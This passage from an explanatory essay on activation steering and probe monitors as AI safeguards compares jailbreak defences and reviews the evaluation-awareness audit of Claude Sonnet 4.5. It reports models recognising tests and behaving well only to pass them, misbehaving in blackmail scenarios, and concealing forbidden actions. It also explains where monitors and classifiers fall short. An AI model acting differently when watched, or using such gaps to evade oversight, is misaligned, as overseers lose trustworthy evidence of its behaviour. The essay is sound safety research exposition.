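| CC-Delta (25 points) | 67.5 | 34.1 | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Filter on answers | 41.8 | 43.1 | 35.6 | 41.3 |

With the 10-point limit, the filter was safer than CC-Delta on all four models. With the 25-point limit, CC-Delta was safer on three, but few services could accept such a large loss. Even then, the safety scores were below 70. Assogba and colleagues consider filters and steering complementary, which seems reasonable because a filter leaves the model's own answers unchanged. The tables don't show how well the two work together.

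With the defence in place, the model still appears to answer most harmless requests. As safety rose, its rate of answering about 16,000 prompts that test for needless refusals fell more slowly than its instruction-following performance.

It is hard to explain why the chosen features work. On Llama, the labels of the top 25 include freedom of speech, musicians, healthy drinks and Java code. On the jailbreaks, all 25 features were less active than on the plain requests, and 19 were never active. The jailbreaks therefore seem to work partly by switching features off, but the labels don't show what those features do. A reviewer would have to judge this control by its test results, as with an unlabelled steering vector.

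Across 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries, neither reconstruction error nor the number of active features consistently predicted how well the defence worked. A team that retrains its dictionary and gets a lower reconstruction error therefore can't assume that a defence built from the new dictionary will work better.

### Controlling a feature is not controlling a behaviour

A model can keep producing a behaviour even while the clamped feature stays exactly where the operator set it. If a dashboard shows the scam feature at zero, the operator knows that the clamping software is running, but still has to count the scam emails the model writes to find out whether the behaviour has stopped.

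Steering along the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. A safe result at one strength therefore doesn't guarantee safety at another, and two controls that pass tests separately can still fail when combined. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results don't show that ordinary features often behave this way.

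The behaviour a test measures also matters. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models at the same strength while the models either answered questionnaires about risk-taking or performed risky tasks. They compared nine ways of computing the steering vector. The directions that changed what the models reported about themselves were largely separate from those that changed what they did. Asking a steered model whether it would help with fraud is therefore a poor substitute for giving it requests for help with fraud.

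### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known safety use of steering is in testing. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran it through scenarios that gave it opportunities to misbehave. The measured rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes a good score hard to interpret because the model may act differently with real users.

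Anthropic used dictionary features to see what had changed during training. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news report in Transformer, describes features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" that grew stronger. These features were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

The researchers then used steering to suppress this awareness. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they used both dictionary features and vectors from contrasting prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as fiction and another presenting it as real. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the rate of misbehaviour with steering at roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the dictionary features did no better. In this audit, the dictionary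 was more useful for noticing the problem than for steering.

The 8% could mean that steering exposed behaviour that test awareness had hidden, or that it disturbed the model and caused new misbehaviour. Google DeepMind calls telling these apart a core difficulty of such work. A drop in how often the model mentions tests doesn't show which happened, because the model may still recognise a test without mentioning it.

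If random directions of the same length raise misbehaviour as much as the awareness vector does, the extra misbehaviour is probably a side effect of steering itself. Another check is to strengthen awareness by steering in the opposite direction, on scenarios where the unsteered model sometimes misbehaves. If awareness suppresses misbehaviour, this should make misbehaviour rarer.

### Why a partial effect can be informative

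Suppose steering removes test awareness in a share s of the scenarios, and the model misbehaves in a share q of the scenarios where it doesn't recognise the test. If it never misbehaves otherwise and steering has no side effects, the measured rate is

s × q

A measured misbehavior rate of 8% could mean that steering worked in 40% of scenarios and the model misbehaved in 20% of those, or that steering worked in 80% and the model misbehaved in 10% of those. The audit can't determine the true rate without knowing s, the share of scenarios in which steering worked. In either case, the original 0% was misleading, which is enough reason to investigate before release.

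A safeguard that worked in only 40% of cases would let most of the scam emails through. In an audit, nobody is trying to defeat the steering and no customer receives the answers. The team can also repeat a scenario at several strengths, read every transcript, and discard the incoherent ones. A failure mostly wastes work, unless the team mistakes it for a sign that the model is safe.

Steering against test awareness is much better at establishing a problem than at ruling one out, so good behaviour under steering is easy to misread. If misbehaviour stays at 0% under steering, the model may be well behaved, or the vector may not have removed its awareness of being tested. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as saying that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* similarly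 distinguishes tests that can rule out a dangerous capability from tests that can establish one.

The same difference appears when researchers steer to test an explanation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. The model got them all right, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt suggested the user would do something harmful with the answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is strong evidence that the feature helps cause the wrong answers, but the model still got about nine questions wrong, and a 7% failure rate could be far too high for a safeguard.

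A developer could strengthen test awareness in live use, since the model behaves better when it recognises a test. The audit tool would then become a safeguard and have to meet all the requirements for one. The model might also respond to a customer's urgent, real problem as if it were imaginary.

### Later Claude models

Newer models recognise tests more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. The model seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations, but the effects on its behaviour were modest so far.

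A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for such cases by translating activations into text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt vector as accurate as possible. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed test awareness that the model hadn't stated. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the team also checked the findings with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

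A judge model scored audit transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2 using internal readings. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. One way to estimate the effect is to run the same scenarios with and without steering that suppresses test awareness. If suppression raised misbehaviour clearly more than steering with random directions did, the unsteered scores would be too favourable. If it didn't, the test would be inconclusive, because the suppression might have failed.

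### Monitors that only read

A monitor reads activations and raises an alarm, but leaves the answer alone. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes

score = w · x + b

from the activation vector x. The team learns the direction w and the constant b from labelled examples. When the score is above a threshold, the service can block the answer, run a slower check or ask a person to look.

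Monitoring is an easier job than steering. The direction only has to indicate that something is present, even if changing it would have no effect on the model's behaviour. Mistakes are also easier to contain. If a monitor flags 0.5% of a million harmless requests, reviewers have 5,000 extra cases, but the other 995,000 requests get the same answers as they would without the monitor. Additive steering on every token could change all million answers.

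Each dictionary feature is supposed to represent a single clear concept, so Google DeepMind's researchers expected monitors built from a few features to work better on unfamiliar prompts. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on detecting harmful intent and found that dictionaries did worse than linear probes, which also need little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave dictionary research a lower priority.

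Other studies that year and the next found similar limits. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested dictionaries on several related jobs, including finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data. Simple methods without a dictionary achieved similar results. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading dictionary types recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right ones.

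Late in 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks, starting with the simplest method that might work. It still considers dictionaries powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of what simple methods can do.

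For the scam control, this advice means training a probe on the contrast sets instead of reusing the steering direction. Like a steering control, the probe needs re-testing after fine-tuning.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. It used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, but now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may miss problems. Another is the growing need to explain real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions.

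The team's main applied goals are to detect misalignment that models don't express in words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. Neither goal requires steering a deployed model. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

This caution applies even more to a clamp, which depends on both a correct reading of the feature and the change having the intended effect on the answer. However, a clamp can be tested directly on the behaviour it is meant to prevent, whereas a monitor for hidden misalignment may have to detect something that nobody can confirm.

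Monitoring also has weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many of the techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops. A monitor also prevents harm only if its alarm leads to action in time. Delaying an email by a few seconds may be enough to stop a scam, but an AI agent that deletes files needs a check before each action.

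### What a provider uses in service

Anthropic's safety documents emphasise measures other than steering, although the company has full access to its models' activations and has run steering in public with Golden Gate Claude. These documents would be a natural place to find steering if it were already a dependable standing safeguard. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes classifiers that guard against misuse in cybersecurity, with a temporarily wider safety margin that causes some false alarms. The *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security, sandboxing, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers among the measures for blocking harmful actions during internal use.

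Between April and September 2026, Anthropic also paid outsiders who found ways past its biological weapons classifiers, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared the results of these bug bounties with those of its own automated attack system. A steering control would need similar testing before a provider could reasonably use it in place of a classifier.

One company's documents can't show that nobody uses steering this way. Another provider might do so, or might not publish the details of its safeguards. But there is no well-known public record of a steering safeguard that has worked across several model versions, so a buyer would have to ask for the provider's own test results.

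### The case for steering as an extra layer

Steering can serve as a quick, temporary fix. Suppose the email company discovers that a new role-play prompt gets its model to write scams. With CC-Delta, the team can compute a vector from pairs of prompts, without collecting any harmful answers. It can deploy the vector without retraining the model, adjust the strength, and remove it once a better fix is ready. The vector adds almost no delay, and users can't switch it off by typing new instructions. Some requests may still get past it, but it doesn't have to stop every attack if a classifier and human reviewers are also in place.

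The main objection is that other safety layers have many of the same advantages. A safety prompt is just as quick to add and remove, and in Assogba and colleagues' tests it barely reduced instruction following. A filter doesn't change the answers to requests it lets through. Computing a steering vector may take an afternoon, but testing it for failures and side effects takes longer, and the team must run those tests even if the vector is temporary.

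An extra layer is also worth only what it adds to the others. Suppose a classifier misses 100 of 1,000 scam requests, and steering on its own stops 60% of scams. If the two failed independently, steering would stop 60 of the remaining 100. But the requests the classifier misses may be unusual in ways that also weaken the steering, so steering might stop only 20. That may not justify making every other answer a little worse. The team should therefore test steering on requests that have already got past the other layers.
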